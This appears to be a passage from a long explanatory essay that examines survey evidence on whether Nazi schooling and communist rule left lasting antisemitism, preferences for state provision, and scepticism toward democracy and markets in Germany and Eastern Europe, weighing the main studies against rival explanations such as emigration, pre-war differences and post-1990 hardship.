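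Neither paper tests whether the loss of a father or post-war hunger explains the hump. The best evidence against both explanations is that Germans born in the 1940s were less than half as likely to be committed antisemites as those born in the 1930s. Children born between 1940 and 1944 also had fathers who were away or dead, and they were very young in the hungry years after 1945. Hardship could still explain the hump if it affected attitudes only in children old enough to understand what was happening and to hear adults blame someone for it. It would also have to explain hostility to Jews in particular. Poverty or a missing father might make a person resentful in general, but the generation's antisemitism remains after controlling for hostility to foreigners and right-wing views.

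This generation may also have picked up antisemitism after the war, as the impressionable years hypothesis implies, because they came of age when many adults were still antisemitic. American military surveys classed almost 40% of Germans as antisemites in 1946, and German surveys found about a third in the early 1950s. But Voigtländer and Voth report that later studies found similar shares into the 1970s, so people born in the 1940s came of age in a similar climate around 1960, yet they stand out much less for antisemitism. If the post-war climate were the main cause, the two generations should look more alike.

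Defensiveness may also explain part of the unusually large gap on the narrow measure. Two of the measure's three statements concern the Nazi past: that Jews exploit their status as victims, and that they share the blame for their persecution. Researchers in Germany call this kind of hostility secondary, or Holocaust-related, antisemitism. People born in the 1930s were too young to have committed the crimes, but many had parents who had supported the regime, and they spent their adult lives hearing about German guilt. Some may have agreed with the statements because they resented the accusation, not because of anything they had learned at school. Defensiveness cannot explain everything, since this generation was also more inclined to deny Jews equal rights and to object to them as neighbours or relatives.

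The persecution itself may also have contributed to lasting antisemitism. *Learning to Participate in Politics* (2017), a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, studies how childhood events shape adult political attitudes by comparing regions and birth years that were more or less exposed to the expulsion of Jews. Children born in the 1930s often grew up in towns whose Jewish residents had fled or been deported, and had no Jewish classmates or neighbours against whom to check what their teachers said. The regime would still have caused any resulting antisemitism, but not through indoctrination in the strict sense.

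Nazi teaching fits the evidence better than any rival explanation, and several of the rivals fit it badly. Voigtländer and Voth also found that the hump in antisemitism was larger in places that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Teaching that built on old prejudice would explain this more naturally than hunger or bombing would. Local differences in access to radio and cinema did not predict the size of the hump.

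### One in ten, and the other nine

People born in the 1930s made up about 17% of the sample, or some 800 respondents with usable answers. About 80 of them, or 10%, were committed antisemites, where the rate of the other generations would have given about 30. The main result therefore rests on roughly 50 additional people across two surveys, which is enough to rule out chance but too few to show how the rate varied by birth year. If nine million Germans born in the 1930s were alive around the time of the surveys, about 900,000 were committed antisemites, around half a million more than there would have been at the rate of other generations.

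Some of the remaining 90% were affected too. In the working paper, committed antisemites averaged 5.3 on the broad measure and everyone else 3.1. A rise of 5.8 percentage points in the share of committed antisemites would raise the generation's average by about 0.13 (5.8% of the 2.2-point difference). The actual gap was 0.35, which leaves about 0.22 for people outside the extreme group. In the safer comparison with others born before 1950, the same calculation leaves about 0.11. Most of this generation were slightly more hostile to Jews than expected, by about 0.1 or 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Their average was about 3.5, still on the friendly side of the midpoint. These figures describe people in their late fifties to seventies, and many who did not qualify as antisemites by then may have believed what they learned when they were ten.

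Social pressure lowers all these shares and could widen the gap with younger Germans. But it doesn't explain as well why the 1930s generation gave more extreme answers than men born in the 1920s, because both groups started school before the post-war taboo on antisemitism existed, and the older men had no obvious reason to be more guarded.

The result seems to conflict with the view that Nazi propaganda had little effect. Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that many historians think propaganda and schooling prepared the ground for the regime's crimes, but that systematic studies have usually found little effect. As examples of such studies, they cite American experiments on mass communication from the 1940s and a 1983 essay by the historian Ian Kershaw on how effective Nazi propaganda was. The regime's films had mixed success. *Jud Süß*, a costume drama with a Jewish villain, filled the cinemas,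 while the cruder *Der ewige Jude* failed.

Voigtländer and Voth attribute the difference to scale, since experiments expose people to a message briefly, while the Nazi state surrounded children with it for years. Age probably matters too, because a campaign that did little to change adults could still have formed children who had heard nothing else. The size of the effect gives both views some support. Twelve years of propaganda, backed by the whole school system, left about one in ten of the most affected generation with extreme views in later life. A sceptic can fairly point out that it failed with most of the others, at least in the long run. But six additional committed antisemites in every hundred people, half a century after the regime fell, is far more than the sceptical studies would suggest.

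Recent German research on antisemitism has focused on whether it is increasing. Reuband, in *Nimmt in Deutschland der Antisemitismus zu?* ("Is antisemitism increasing in Germany?"), lists the available survey series and notes that ALLBUS has covered antisemitism less often than the others but over a longer period. Meulemann, in *Sind die Deutschen antisemitisch (geworden)?* ("Are the Germans antisemitic, or have they become so?"), argues that researchers should study opinion separately from antisemitic incidents, because average opinion does not rise and fall with the number of incidents. Likewise, the 1930s generation's survey answers show what they were prepared to say about Jews, not how they treated them. New surveys can add little about this generation, since its youngest members turn 87 in 2026.

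## Did East German communism create a lasting preference for state provision?

Researchers can look for the effects of communism by comparing East and West Germans as well as different generations. Germany had one political system until 1945, two from then until 1990, and one again afterwards. For Nazism, researchers can only compare generations, because every German child of the late 1930s grew up under the regime.

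The economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used East Germany's history to ask whether a regime changes what people want from the state in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007). They thought 45 years of communism might have turned East Germans towards free markets, which they called a resistance effect, or left them with a lasting belief that the state was essential to their welfare. The survey answers clearly favoured the second possibility.

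### The question and the answers

The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same households every year. It began in West Germany in 1984 and added East Germans in 1990. In 1997 and 2002 it asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, raising a family and needing care. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "only the state" to "only private forces", with an equal role for both in the middle.

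Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted the answers "only the state" and "mostly the state" as a pro-state preference. They classed anyone who had lived in the East before reunification as East German, regardless of where that person lived when surveyed. The table shows the share of each group with a pro-state preference in 1997, based on about 6,100 West Germans and 3,700 East Germans.

| Financial security for | West Germans | East Germans | Difference (points) |
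|---|---|---|---|
| The unemployed | 63.2% | 78.9% | 15.6 |
| The sick | 34.5% | 52.8% | 18.3 |
| Families | 32.8% | 49.1% | 16.3 |
| The old | 38.5% | 56.1% | 17.6 |
| People needing care | 40.8% | 56.4% | 15.7 |

The difference was similar on all five questions, but East and West Germans' views had much in common. Both groups were most likely to want the state to provide for the unemployed and least likely to want it to provide for families. On every question except unemployment, between 44% and 51% of East Germans wanted private forces to do at least half the work.

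East and West Germans also differed in age, income and occupation, which could have influenced their answers. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a probit model to compare people of the same age, sex, education, occupation, employment status, household size and household income. East Germans were still 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state in 1997. The gap was 14.8 to 17.8 points in a 2023 re-estimate that added a later survey round. These gaps are close to the unadjusted ones, so differences in personal circumstances can explain very little of the gap.

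### Could poverty explain the gap?

East Germans were poorer than West Germans, so they stood to gain more from state provision. In 1997 average income in the East was about 80% of the western level, and unemployment was roughly twice as high. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's model already allowed for household income, and the East-West gap in support for state provision changed little when they added other measures of self-interest. These were each household's estimated chance of receiving state benefits, home ownership and income from savings as signs of wealth, and whether people's incomes were about to rise.

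People's answers did follow their interests in other ways, which makes the answers more credible. The unemployed were keener than others on state help for the unemployed, and the self-employed were less keen on state provision of every kind. Voting was also consistent with these answers, since the successor to East Germany's ruling party won about 20% of the eastern vote in the 1998 federal election and only 1% or 2% in the West.

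People can also favour state provision out of self-interest because their region gains from it. Someone with a good income in a poor region may still benefit from a school or a subsidised employer that taxpayers elsewhere paid for. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated how much each state received per person from the federal government, other states and the social security system. When they added these transfers to the model, the East–West gap shrank by about a quarter on average. It shrank most on support for the unemployed, by nearly 40%, and least on support for families, by about 17%.

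The estimate of a quarter is rough because the transfers follow the East-West division almost exactly. In 1997 each of the five eastern states received more than 9,500 marks per person, while every western state except Bremen received less than 7,000. That left few comparable regions for estimating how transfers alone affect opinion. It is also debatable whether this quarter should count as an effect of communism. If communism made the East poor, it also made East Germans more dependent on redistribution, but they would want help because they were poor, not because of anything they had come to believe.

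### Larger gaps among older people

If life under communism produced the gap, the gap should be larger among people who lived under it longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans within five groups of birth years. The table converts their estimates into percentage points, using the average West German's chance of a pro-state preference in 1997 as the baseline. The second column counts years under communism from age six.

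| Born | Years under communism | Unemployed | Sick | Families | Old | Needing care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1975 | 8 or fewer | 11 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 1961–75 | 9–23 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 1946–60 | 24–38 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 1931–45 | 39–45 | 21 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
| Before 1931 | 45 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 32 | 23 |

The 2006 manuscript reports a 49-point gap between the oldest East and West Germans on security in old age. That must be a mistake, because its coefficients allow a gap of at most 32 points. The pattern does not depend on this figure.

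The gap between East and West Germans was two to ten times as large among people born before 1946 as among those born after 1975. It was nearly the same in the two oldest groups, who had spent about the same number of years under communism. But the gap did not grow steadily with each additional year under the regime. People born between 1961 and 1975 had lived under it for much longer than those born after 1975, but on three of the five questions their gap was about the same or smaller. Most of the increase came among people born before 1961.

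In the West, older people were slightly less likely than younger ones to favour the state, while in the East they were more likely to. If growing older has the same effect on both sides, it cannot explain this difference. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also tested whether 21 other characteristics, such as sex or education, had different effects in East and West. Only 8 of the 105 results were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about five at the usual threshold, and none of these characteristics showed a consistent difference across all the questions, as age did.

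People from each of the five eastern states and East Berlin were significantly more pro-state than West Germans in 1997, so the gap was not due to one unusual region. It was generally smallest for people from Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, in the north.

### Why German division looked like a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event puts similar people into different conditions, much as a lottery would. Researchers can then attribute later differences between the groups to those conditions.

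German division arguably works as a natural experiment because the Allies divided the country for reasons unrelated to what Germans thought about the state. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln report that average income per person in 1928 was 1,203 marks in both the later East and the later West. In 1936 it was 1,169 marks in the later East and 1,200 in the later West. The shares of people working in industry, farming and trade had also been similar around 1900.

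They also looked for earlier political differences. In the 1898 election, the Social Democrats led in about as many constituencies in the later East as in the later West. The largest party in the West was the Catholic Zentrum, which was friendlier to state intervention than the Conservatives, who were strong in the East. The researchers concluded that, if anything, the West had been the more pro-state half. Prussia had covered much of the East and large parts of the West, so they could also test whether a Prussian tradition of strong government explained the gap. People from formerly Prussian regions did not answer differently from others.

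### The East before communism

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) argue in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that the two populations were never comparable in the way a natural experiment requires. The Allies had agreed on the occupation zones in September 1944, so American and British troops, who had pushed deep into the later East Germany by May 1945, handed that area over. Apart from a few small exchanges of territory, the border followed the old boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces. It therefore separated regions that already had their own histories and cultures.

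Becker and colleagues collected data on 202 counties in what became East Germany and 652 in what became West Germany, leaving out Berlin. The table compares the two groups, and its last column gives the East-West difference for only the 59 counties that touched the future border.

| | Later West | Later East | Difference (points) | Difference at the border (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% | +11.8 | +7.3 |
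| Self-employed, 1925 | 27.3% | 18.9% | −8.4 | −3.9 |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Vote for all left parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% | +15.2 | +2.8 |
| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% | +6.0 | +3.7 |
| Births outside marriage, 1937 | 6.7% | 10.0% | +3.3 | +1.4 |

The future East Germany had the same average income as the future West, but more factory workers and fewer self-employed people. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found these two groups at opposite ends of opinion on state provision. The East was also far more Protestant, at 91% against 49%, but its Protestants took communion less often than those in the West. Becker and colleagues cite the historian Lucian Hölscher's suggestion that people in parts of the East had drifted away from the church long before 1945, and that this made them more receptive to socialism.

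The difference in the left vote is the most damaging of these figures, but it overstates how far the two halves disagreed about state provision. Only 4% of voters in what became East Germany chose the Zentrum or its Bavarian sister party, compared with 36% in the West, and Zentrum voters were not necessarily hostile to state welfare. The nationalist conservatives also did better in the East, winning 25% against 15%. If left-wing voters were 40 points more likely than everyone else to want the state to provide, a 15-point difference in the left vote would have meant a 6-point difference in views, well short of the 1997 gap.

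In the 59 counties along the border, the east-west difference in the left vote was too small to distinguish from zero, though the difference in the blue-collar share was still clear. Comparing only people from these counties would avoid most of the political problem but leave far fewer respondents, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln did not attempt it.

The occupation widened the differences between the two halves of Germany. Reparations cost East Germans 1,065 marks per person and West Germans 23, and by 1948 eastern industry had 69% of the capital it had in 1936. The war and its aftermath also left 74 men for every 100 women in the Soviet zone, compared with 79 to 84 in the western zones. Becker and colleagues suggest that such losses may have increased East Germans' demand for state help in the early years. If so, the cause would be the Soviet occupation rather than life in East Germany.

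### The people who left

About 875,000 people moved from the Soviet zone to the western zones from the end of the war to 1949. Another 2.75 million left East Germany for the West between September 1950 and the end of 1961, the year the Berlin Wall went up. Together they made up about a fifth of the population. Becker and colleagues think people who disliked communism were probably more inclined to go, which would have left a more pro-state population behind.

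Becker and colleagues support this with a 1971 survey that asked people what they had been doing in 1939. Of those who had moved from East to West, 61% had more than basic schooling, compared with 39% of local West Germans. The movers were also more likely to have been white-collar workers, civil servants or self-employed. In later surveys, people who had left the East before 1961 wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because it compares the leavers with West Germans rather than with people who stayed in the East. Some leavers were also fleeing the Soviet army or joining relatives rather than escaping socialism.

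Emigration affects the comparison twice, by removing people from the eastern population and adding them to the western one. Under Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's definition, someone who moved from Leipzig to Cologne in 1955 is a West German because she lived in the West before reunification.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that 45% of both East and West Germans favoured state provision in 1945, but only 25% of the East Germans who later left did. Once a fifth of the East's population had gone, 50% of those who stayed would have favoured it. The leavers' arrival would also have lowered the western share by about a point, so emigration would have produced a gap of about 6 points.

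If that gap and the pre-war one had both lasted in full until 1997, they would account for about 12 of the 15 to 18 points, or about 6 if half had worn off. The controls for education and occupation should already have removed some of this, though they cannot remove an outlook that people picked up from their parents. The critics' objections could plausibly explain a third of the gap, but they could explain nearly all of it only if views from the 1920s had lasted unchanged for the next seventy years.

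### The direction of the bias

Becker and colleagues use the differences between East and West Germans before 1945 to predict the direction of the error in each group of studies, but they do not re-estimate the gap. A simple comparison exaggerates the effect of communism if East Germans already leaned towards an attitude, and understates it if they leaned the other way.

They expect studies that compare only East and West Germany to overestimate communism's effect on political preferences, because the East already favored the left more before communism and because people who disliked communism left. But they think it is beyond reasonable doubt that communism had some effect.

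Communist rule seems to have had a resistance effect near the inner-German border, turning people against the ruling party. East Germans there had harder lives than others, with forced relocations and frequent controls. After reunification, they were less likely than other East Germans to vote for the party's successor, according to a 2018 study by Alexandra Avdeenko. Before the Nazis came to power, the communist vote in these places had been, if anything, higher than in the rest of the East, so the regime's harshness probably reduced support by more than the later votes suggest.

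Becker and colleagues also expect comparisons of East and West Germans to overestimate the regime's effect on views about gender roles, although they do not doubt that it had one. East Germans hold more egalitarian views than West Germans, and East German policy encouraged mothers to work. But in 1925, women in what became East Germany were already more likely to have jobs than women in what became West Germany. The region was also largely Protestant, which Becker and colleagues associate with smaller differences between the sexes. Some researchers dispute the pre-war difference in employment because they find little or none, or even the opposite, when they measure women's share of all workers instead of the share of women who work. Becker and colleagues prefer the share of women who work because it does not depend on how many men had jobs.

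Births outside marriage show how hard it can be to separate the regime's effects from older regional differences. In 1937, the share of births outside marriage was 3 percentage points higher in the area that became East Germany than in the area that became West Germany. By 2009 the gap was almost 32 points, with 58% of eastern births and 27% of western births outside marriage. The gap clearly predates communism, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it would have grown if the country had never been divided.

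### What the reply answers and what it leaves open

Defenders of the original study replied in 2023 that the criticism does not undermine it, because the gap grows with the time people lived under communism and because individuals changed their minds after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had already made both arguments in their own defence. Becker and colleagues partly agree: they consider years under communism a better measure than a simple East-West division, and changes after 1990 more reliable evidence than the size of the gap.

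The gap was much larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. This rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that East Germans of every generation inherited the same leaning from the 1920s, because the gap would then be about the same at every age.

Emigration, however, might also account for part of the difference between generations. The gap was largest among people born before 1946, and those who chose to leave before the Wall went up were mostly born before about 1943, so their departure changed the older generations directly. It could affect people born in the 1960s and 1970s only through their parents. The political culture of the 1920s might also have contributed, since it may have been strongest among people who grew up in it and weaker in each later generation. The reply to the critics assumes that these earlier differences were the same across ages,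 which the critics need not accept.

The evidence on individuals is stronger because it comes from the same people at different times. Among respondents who answered in both 1997 and 2002, the gap between East and West narrowed on all five questions, though the change on families was not statistically significant. This should not have happened if people with fixed views had sorted themselves into two countries before 1961. The narrowing also makes it less likely that views from 1924 lasted until 1997 unless something sustained them, since people who had shared a system for only seven years were already revising their views.

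However, East Germans whose parents had voted for the left in 1924 could become less pro-state after 1990 just as easily as those whom the regime had persuaded. The narrowing therefore shows that the gap was not wholly fixed in people's characters, but not how much of the 1997 gap came from communism and how much from earlier differences. The narrowing also slowed sharply after 2002. Some evidence suggests that Germans born after reunification to East German parents still lean towards the state. If families can hand down such views after communism, they could have done so before and during it.

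The evidence from East Germans who moved to the West is similarly ambiguous. These movers, about 7% of the East Germans in the survey, were more pro-state than West Germans, but on most questions the gap was about half as large as for East Germans who had stayed. Life in the West may have changed their views, or less pro-state people may have been more likely to move, as before 1961. The movers were also younger, at 34 on average against 45, although the model adjusted for age.

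The panel first included the question in 1997, and no argument can make up for the lack of an earlier survey. In the preceding seven years, much of eastern industry had closed and the state had paid for pensions, retraining and unemployment benefit on a huge scale. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln control for a person's current income and job, but not for what had happened to that person since 1990. If an East German lost her job at 50, found another, and concluded that nobody should have to rely on an employer, the 1997 figures would count her view as evidence of communism's effect on her.

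## Do more years under communism mean less support for democracy and markets?

East Germans who had lived longer under communism wanted more from the state, but evidence from one country is not enough to tell whether the cause was communism or something peculiar to Germany. Pop-Eleches and Tucker looked for a similar pattern across the former Soviet bloc, whose countries had very different pre-communist histories. They measured attitudes to democracy and capitalism, the two things communist doctrine most clearly opposed.

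### The surveys and the two indices

The data come from the Post-Communist Publics Study, which interviewed people in 12 formerly communist countries between 1990 and 1992 and in 14 between 1998 and 2001. About 27,000 people answered the questions on democracy, and about 24,500 answered those on capitalism.

The democracy index combines five questions, which cover whether elections are a desirable way to choose leaders, whether the country needs parties and a parliament, whether democracy would solve or worsen its problems, and whether one party or several would be better. Most of these questions name particular institutions, which helps because people might not all have meant the same thing by "democracy". Communist governments used the word for their own states, as in the German Democratic Republic.

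The capitalism index measures whether people associated capitalism with inequality, selfishness, repression and corruption, as communist propaganda did, or thought it was the best system for their country. These questions are harder to interpret, because a Russian who linked capitalism with corruption in the late 1990s might have been repeating what she learned at school or describing what she saw around her.

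Pop-Eleches and Tucker then estimated how the two indices changed with each year a person had lived under communism from age six onward. They controlled for age, sex, education, religion and size of town, and for the country's economic conditions and level of democracy.

### What 30 more years went with

The table shows the results for 30 additional years of exposure, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Only the two estimates in the first column without country and year fixed effects come directly from the article. The others are calculated from its coefficients.

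| Fall in support for | 30 more years of exposure, same age | 30 years older, with 30 more years of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, all countries pooled | 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| Democracy, within the same country and year | about 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| Capitalism, all countries pooled | 0.25 | about 0.2 |
| Capitalism, within the same country and year | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |

Comparing people only within the same country and year cut the effect on support for democracy by about 60% but hardly changed the effect on support for capitalism. Much of the first democracy estimate therefore came from differences between countries. Russians, for instance, had lived under communism for longer than Poles, but the two countries also differed long before 1917. The smaller estimate is safer, although it would be too low if the extra decades of communism did make whole countries less supportive of democracy.

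An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is modest. On average, someone with 30 more years under communism would be less favourable to democracy than about 57% of people of the same age without those extra years. This difference is about the same as that between people with and without secondary education, and less than half the difference associated with higher education. Attitudes to capitalism varied much less with education, so years under communism predicted them better than schooling did.

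The second column shows how much the democracy result depends on the adjustment for age. In Poland in 1990, a 50-year-old had 44 years of exposure to communism and a 20-year-old had 14. The model predicts almost the same support for democracy from both, because it estimates that age raised support by nearly as much as exposure lowered it. The estimated effect of communism is therefore mostly a prediction that the older person would have supported democracy more without it.

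Pop-Eleches and Tucker have some evidence for this. Support for democracy also rose with age in West Germany, the only country in the study that had never been communist, and at almost the same rate. Their note prints both rates ten times too large, judging by the article's main results. But older West Germans had also lived in a democracy for longer than younger ones, and may have come to value it through experience rather than ageing. If so, the result would still reflect the regime, but because East Europeans had missed that experience rather than because they had learned to oppose democracy.

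The result for capitalism depends less on this adjustment. Older people's answers were visibly more hostile to capitalism than those of younger people in the same country, and the model's estimate of the separate effect of age is almost zero. Attributing the whole difference to communism could still be wrong.

### The pattern in 14 countries

To check whether a few countries produced the average result, Pop-Eleches and Tucker re-estimated it leaving out one country at a time, and found little change. They also estimated the effect on support for democracy separately for each country, and it was negative and statistically significant in 13 of the 14. Its size ranged from 0.002 to 0.008 points on the index per year of exposure, or about 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations over 30 years.

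The exception was East Germany, where the estimate was slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Slovenia was the only exception for capitalism. The authors suggest that East Germans may have differed because they had access to West German media during the Cold War and because their country was absorbed into an existing democracy.

If Western broadcasts weakened the regime's teaching, the difference between East Germans and other East Europeans arose under communism. If absorption into West Germany mattered, East Germans might have held similar views to other East Europeans in 1989 and changed them soon afterwards, or they might have been spared experiences that turned others against democracy. Under this second explanation, what happened after communism affects the estimates.

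The similar results in 13 countries are good evidence against explanations based on one nation's history, but they do not settle the problem of age, because all 14 estimates assume the same effect of age.

### Living through communism or living after it

In *Communism's Shadow*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2017) used the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries, to compare people in post-communist countries with people elsewhere. Between 1990 and 2009, people in post-communist countries were on average less supportive of democracy and markets and more supportive of state welfare, but no more supportive of gender equality.

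The democracy comparison uses 164 surveys from 83 countries, 24 of them post-communist. Of these 24, only Russia and Kyrgyzstan were near the very bottom in support for democracy. Most of the others were below the world average, and very few were in the top third.

Pop-Eleches and Tucker consider two explanations for these gaps. The first is that conditions in post-communist countries differed from those elsewhere. Suppose people everywhere like markets when their incomes are rising. If half the population has rising incomes in most countries but only a fifth does in post-communist ones, post-communist citizens will be more sceptical of markets even though they form their opinions in the same way. The second is that people had lived through communism and kept some of what it taught them.

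In *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview published by ZOiS, a Berlin research centre on Eastern Europe, Tucker said that if conditions caused the gap, it should close as they become more normal, but if the experience of communism caused it, it should narrow only as older generations die.

To test the first explanation, the researchers measured the average gap between post-communist citizens and everyone else, then added groups of possible causes to the model. The first group described countries before communism, including their wealth, literacy, religion and geography. Others described the population, political system and economy at the time of the survey, including how much output had grown or shrunk since 1989, and conditions at the end of communism, such as the size of the state sector. If any of these had caused the gap, adding it to the model should have made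 the gap shrink or disappear.

Some groups of variables shrank the gap substantially, but no combination removed it. With all the pre-communist and contemporary conditions included, three of the four gaps were larger than before these were added. At least one author had expected economic conditions to explain most of the difference.

For support for democracy, however, the gap stayed about the same size with the full set of controls. In an alternative statistical model in an appendix, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The claim that current conditions cannot explain post-communist attitudes is therefore less secure for democracy than the book's general summary suggests.

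The second explanation fit the evidence better. Each additional year under communism went with less support for democracy and markets and more support for state welfare. The authors compare exposure to communism with exposure to the sun, where the risk of sunburn rises with time outdoors but also depends on the sun's strength and the use of sunscreen. A year under communism could likewise have had more effect where the regime pushed its message harder, and less on people with a source of resistance, such as a church. Almost all the groups they examined showed some effect of exposure.

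The three attitudes also differed in how closely they were tied to communist doctrine. One-party rule was central to the ideology but unpopular, and demands to end it united the opposition movements of 1989. State welfare was less central to the original doctrine but became one of the more popular features of communist rule. People may have grown used to it, so a lasting preference for it is weaker evidence that indoctrination worked than lasting scepticism about multiparty democracy is.

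### Left-wing and anti-democratic at once

If people absorbed communist doctrine as a whole, they should combine left-wing views with weak support for democracy. Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2019), in *Communist Legacies and Left-Authoritarianism*, tested this with 157 World Values Survey rounds from 88 countries. They classed people as left-authoritarian if they chose 1 to 4 on a ten-point scale from left to right and scored below the median on support for democracy. About 14% of people in post-communist countries met both conditions, compared with 10% elsewhere.

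Post-communist citizens leaned further left than others only if they were lukewarm about democracy, and they were less supportive of democracy only if they were on the left. Right-wingers in Poland or Russia supported democracy about as much as right-wingers in the rest of the world. This is what one would expect if some people had accepted the regime's outlook and others had rejected it. It would be surprising if people had simply become disillusioned with elections, since that could happen to voters of any leaning.

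Each year under communism raised the chance of being left-authoritarian by about 0.3 percentage points, and the estimate was the same in comparisons limited to people from the same country. People who lived through the full 45 years of East European communism were more than twice as likely to be left-authoritarian as people in countries that had never been communist, and more than three times as likely as compatriots who came of age after communism fell.

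People in post-communist countries who had no exposure to communism were 5.6 percentage points less likely to be left-authoritarian than comparable people elsewhere. Each additional year of exposure was associated with a 0.3-point increase, so closing that gap would have taken about 19 years. The higher average share of left-authoritarians in post-communist countries therefore reflects a much higher share among the old and a lower share among the young.

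Dinas and Northmore-Ball (2020), in *The ideological shadow of authoritarianism*, found a similar divide but interpreted it as a reaction against dictators. In their study of new democracies in Europe and Latin America, older generations in formerly left-wing dictatorships leaned left, while those born after Stalin's era leaned away from the left. Repression strengthened the reaction against the dictator's side, and indoctrination weakened it. Both studies suggest that an average can hide opposite effects, though they disagree about how much of the pattern to attribute to resistance.

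How the regime ended may also have mattered. *Alternative Legacies of Authoritarianism* (2021), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, presents evidence that citizens lean towards the former dictator's side in countries where the old rulers negotiated their exit and their party remained strong. A successor party in these countries could keep the old ideas respectable, so people's views would partly reflect the politics of the 1990s.

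Benefits under the old regime could also have influenced people's views. Neundorf and Gerschewski (2020) found that dictatorships that spread social and economic benefits widely left a stronger anti-democratic legacy than those that excluded much of the population. People from groups that had done well under a dictatorship were also more critical of democracy afterwards than people from groups it had discriminated against. Communist regimes generally distributed benefits widely, so some of their citizens may have based their views on how their lives changed after 1989 rather than on what the regime had taught them.

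### Could the hardship of the 1990s explain it?

Output collapsed in many post-communist countries in the early 1990s, and inflation destroyed people's savings. As in East Germany, hardship after 1989 might explain attitudes that the researchers attribute to communism.

Pop-Eleches answered this objection in the ZOiS interview. Attitudes were fairly uniform across countries, even though some suffered economic collapse and others did relatively well, which suggests that communism mattered more than the transition. An article for general readers on the website Good Authority also reports much less evidence for economic crises as an explanation than for years under communism.

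The effect of years under communism on support for democracy was four times as large in some countries as in others, but its direction was almost always the same. This is good evidence against the claim that attitudes simply followed each country's economic performance. The book's models also controlled for the fall in output since 1989, and the gaps remained. In 1990, before the slump had run its course and less than half a year after the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, most Romanians voted for what Pop-Eleches, who grew up there, calls a thinly disguised communist successor party.

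But Pop-Eleches and Tucker's own figures suggest that the 1990s had a large effect on attitudes to capitalism. In their 2014 study, support for capitalism fell by about 0.05 points on the index each calendar year, after controlling for exposure and economic conditions. Over eight years this comes to about 0.4 points, more than twice the difference associated with 30 additional years of communism. They say the fall fits the common belief that painful reforms turned people against markets. Support for democracy showed no clear fall over the same years, so hardship is a weaker explanation for the democracy result.

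People with more years under communism were more hostile to capitalism than others in the same country, and a general fall in support does not explain this difference. Hardship could explain it only if it fell more heavily on them, which it may well have done. A 50-year-old engineer in a closed steelworks had fewer chances to start again than a 25-year-old, and a pensioner could not earn back lost savings. Comparing people within the same country and year does not rule out this explanation, and neither does controlling for national output, because hardship may have differed between people in the same country.

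Controlling for age does not fully separate the effect of age from the effect of years under communism. In the worldwide comparisons, most of the information about age comes from countries that were never communist. If being old was harder in Russia than in Sweden in 1995, any effect of that extra hardship on older Russians' views would look like an effect of their years under communism.

The 2014 study did not control for a person's income or employment. The 2019 study controlled for household income and still found a clear effect of exposure, which weakens the objection. But, as in the East German study, current income does not measure what people had lost since communism fell.

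People who were young when communism fell provide another test of the two explanations. In the 2019 study, those with little or no exposure to communism were less likely than their counterparts elsewhere to be left-authoritarian, even though they lived in the same troubled countries as their parents. This favours exposure as the explanation, unless the young coped better with the troubles. The evidence on welfare is less favourable to it. Pop-Eleches and Tucker found much higher support for state welfare in post-communist countries than elsewhere, even among generations with very little exposure. They suggest that older people passed the preference on, but living in a post-communist country could also have produced it.

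The book's evidence over time suggests that hardship and exposure to communism may have acted in combination. Distrust of democracy and capitalism grew in the early years of the transition, mainly among people with long exposure. If hardship alone had caused this, people with little exposure should have reacted in much the same way, unless they suffered less. Exposure alone doesn't explain the growth either, because distrust should then have been strongest at the start.

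*Dictators and Their Subjects* (Neundorf and Pop-Eleches 2020) presents a framework that allows for both causes. It describes governments, churches, families and friends as competing influences on what a person believes, so people may adopt a regime's doctrine, reject it or withdraw from politics. After the regime falls, the new government also competes for influence. Its success depends partly on how committed its leaders are to their own values, and on how its economic and political performance compares with the old regime's. The essay introduces a collection of studies and does not test the framework with new data.

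On this account, the slump of the 1990s would have made it harder for new governments to persuade people who had learned that capitalism meant inequality and corruption. Many of those people then saw both increase. Their answers to the capitalism questions would reflect both the old lessons and the new experience, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

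## Was it the schooling, or life under the regime?

An East German girl of the 1970s was taught in civics lessons that a socialist state provides for its people. The state also ran the clinic where she was vaccinated and the factory where her mother worked, and her parents knew what not to say in front of strangers. If she thinks at 50 that the state should look after old people, any of these could be the reason.

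The usual measure of exposure, years lived under the regime, cannot separate the effects of schooling from those of the rest of life there, because the lessons, the planned economy, the broadcasts and the parents' caution all began and ended at roughly the same dates.

### Doctrine or habit

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln acknowledged this problem in their East German study. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research digest of the study, quotes them as saying that the East-West gap could come from indoctrination or be "simply due to becoming used to an intrusive public sector".

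Both explanations predict that East Germans would favour the state, and both fit the larger gap among older people, who had more lessons and had relied on the state for longer. Both also fit the way the gap narrowed after 1990, since people can forget what they were taught or get used to a new system.

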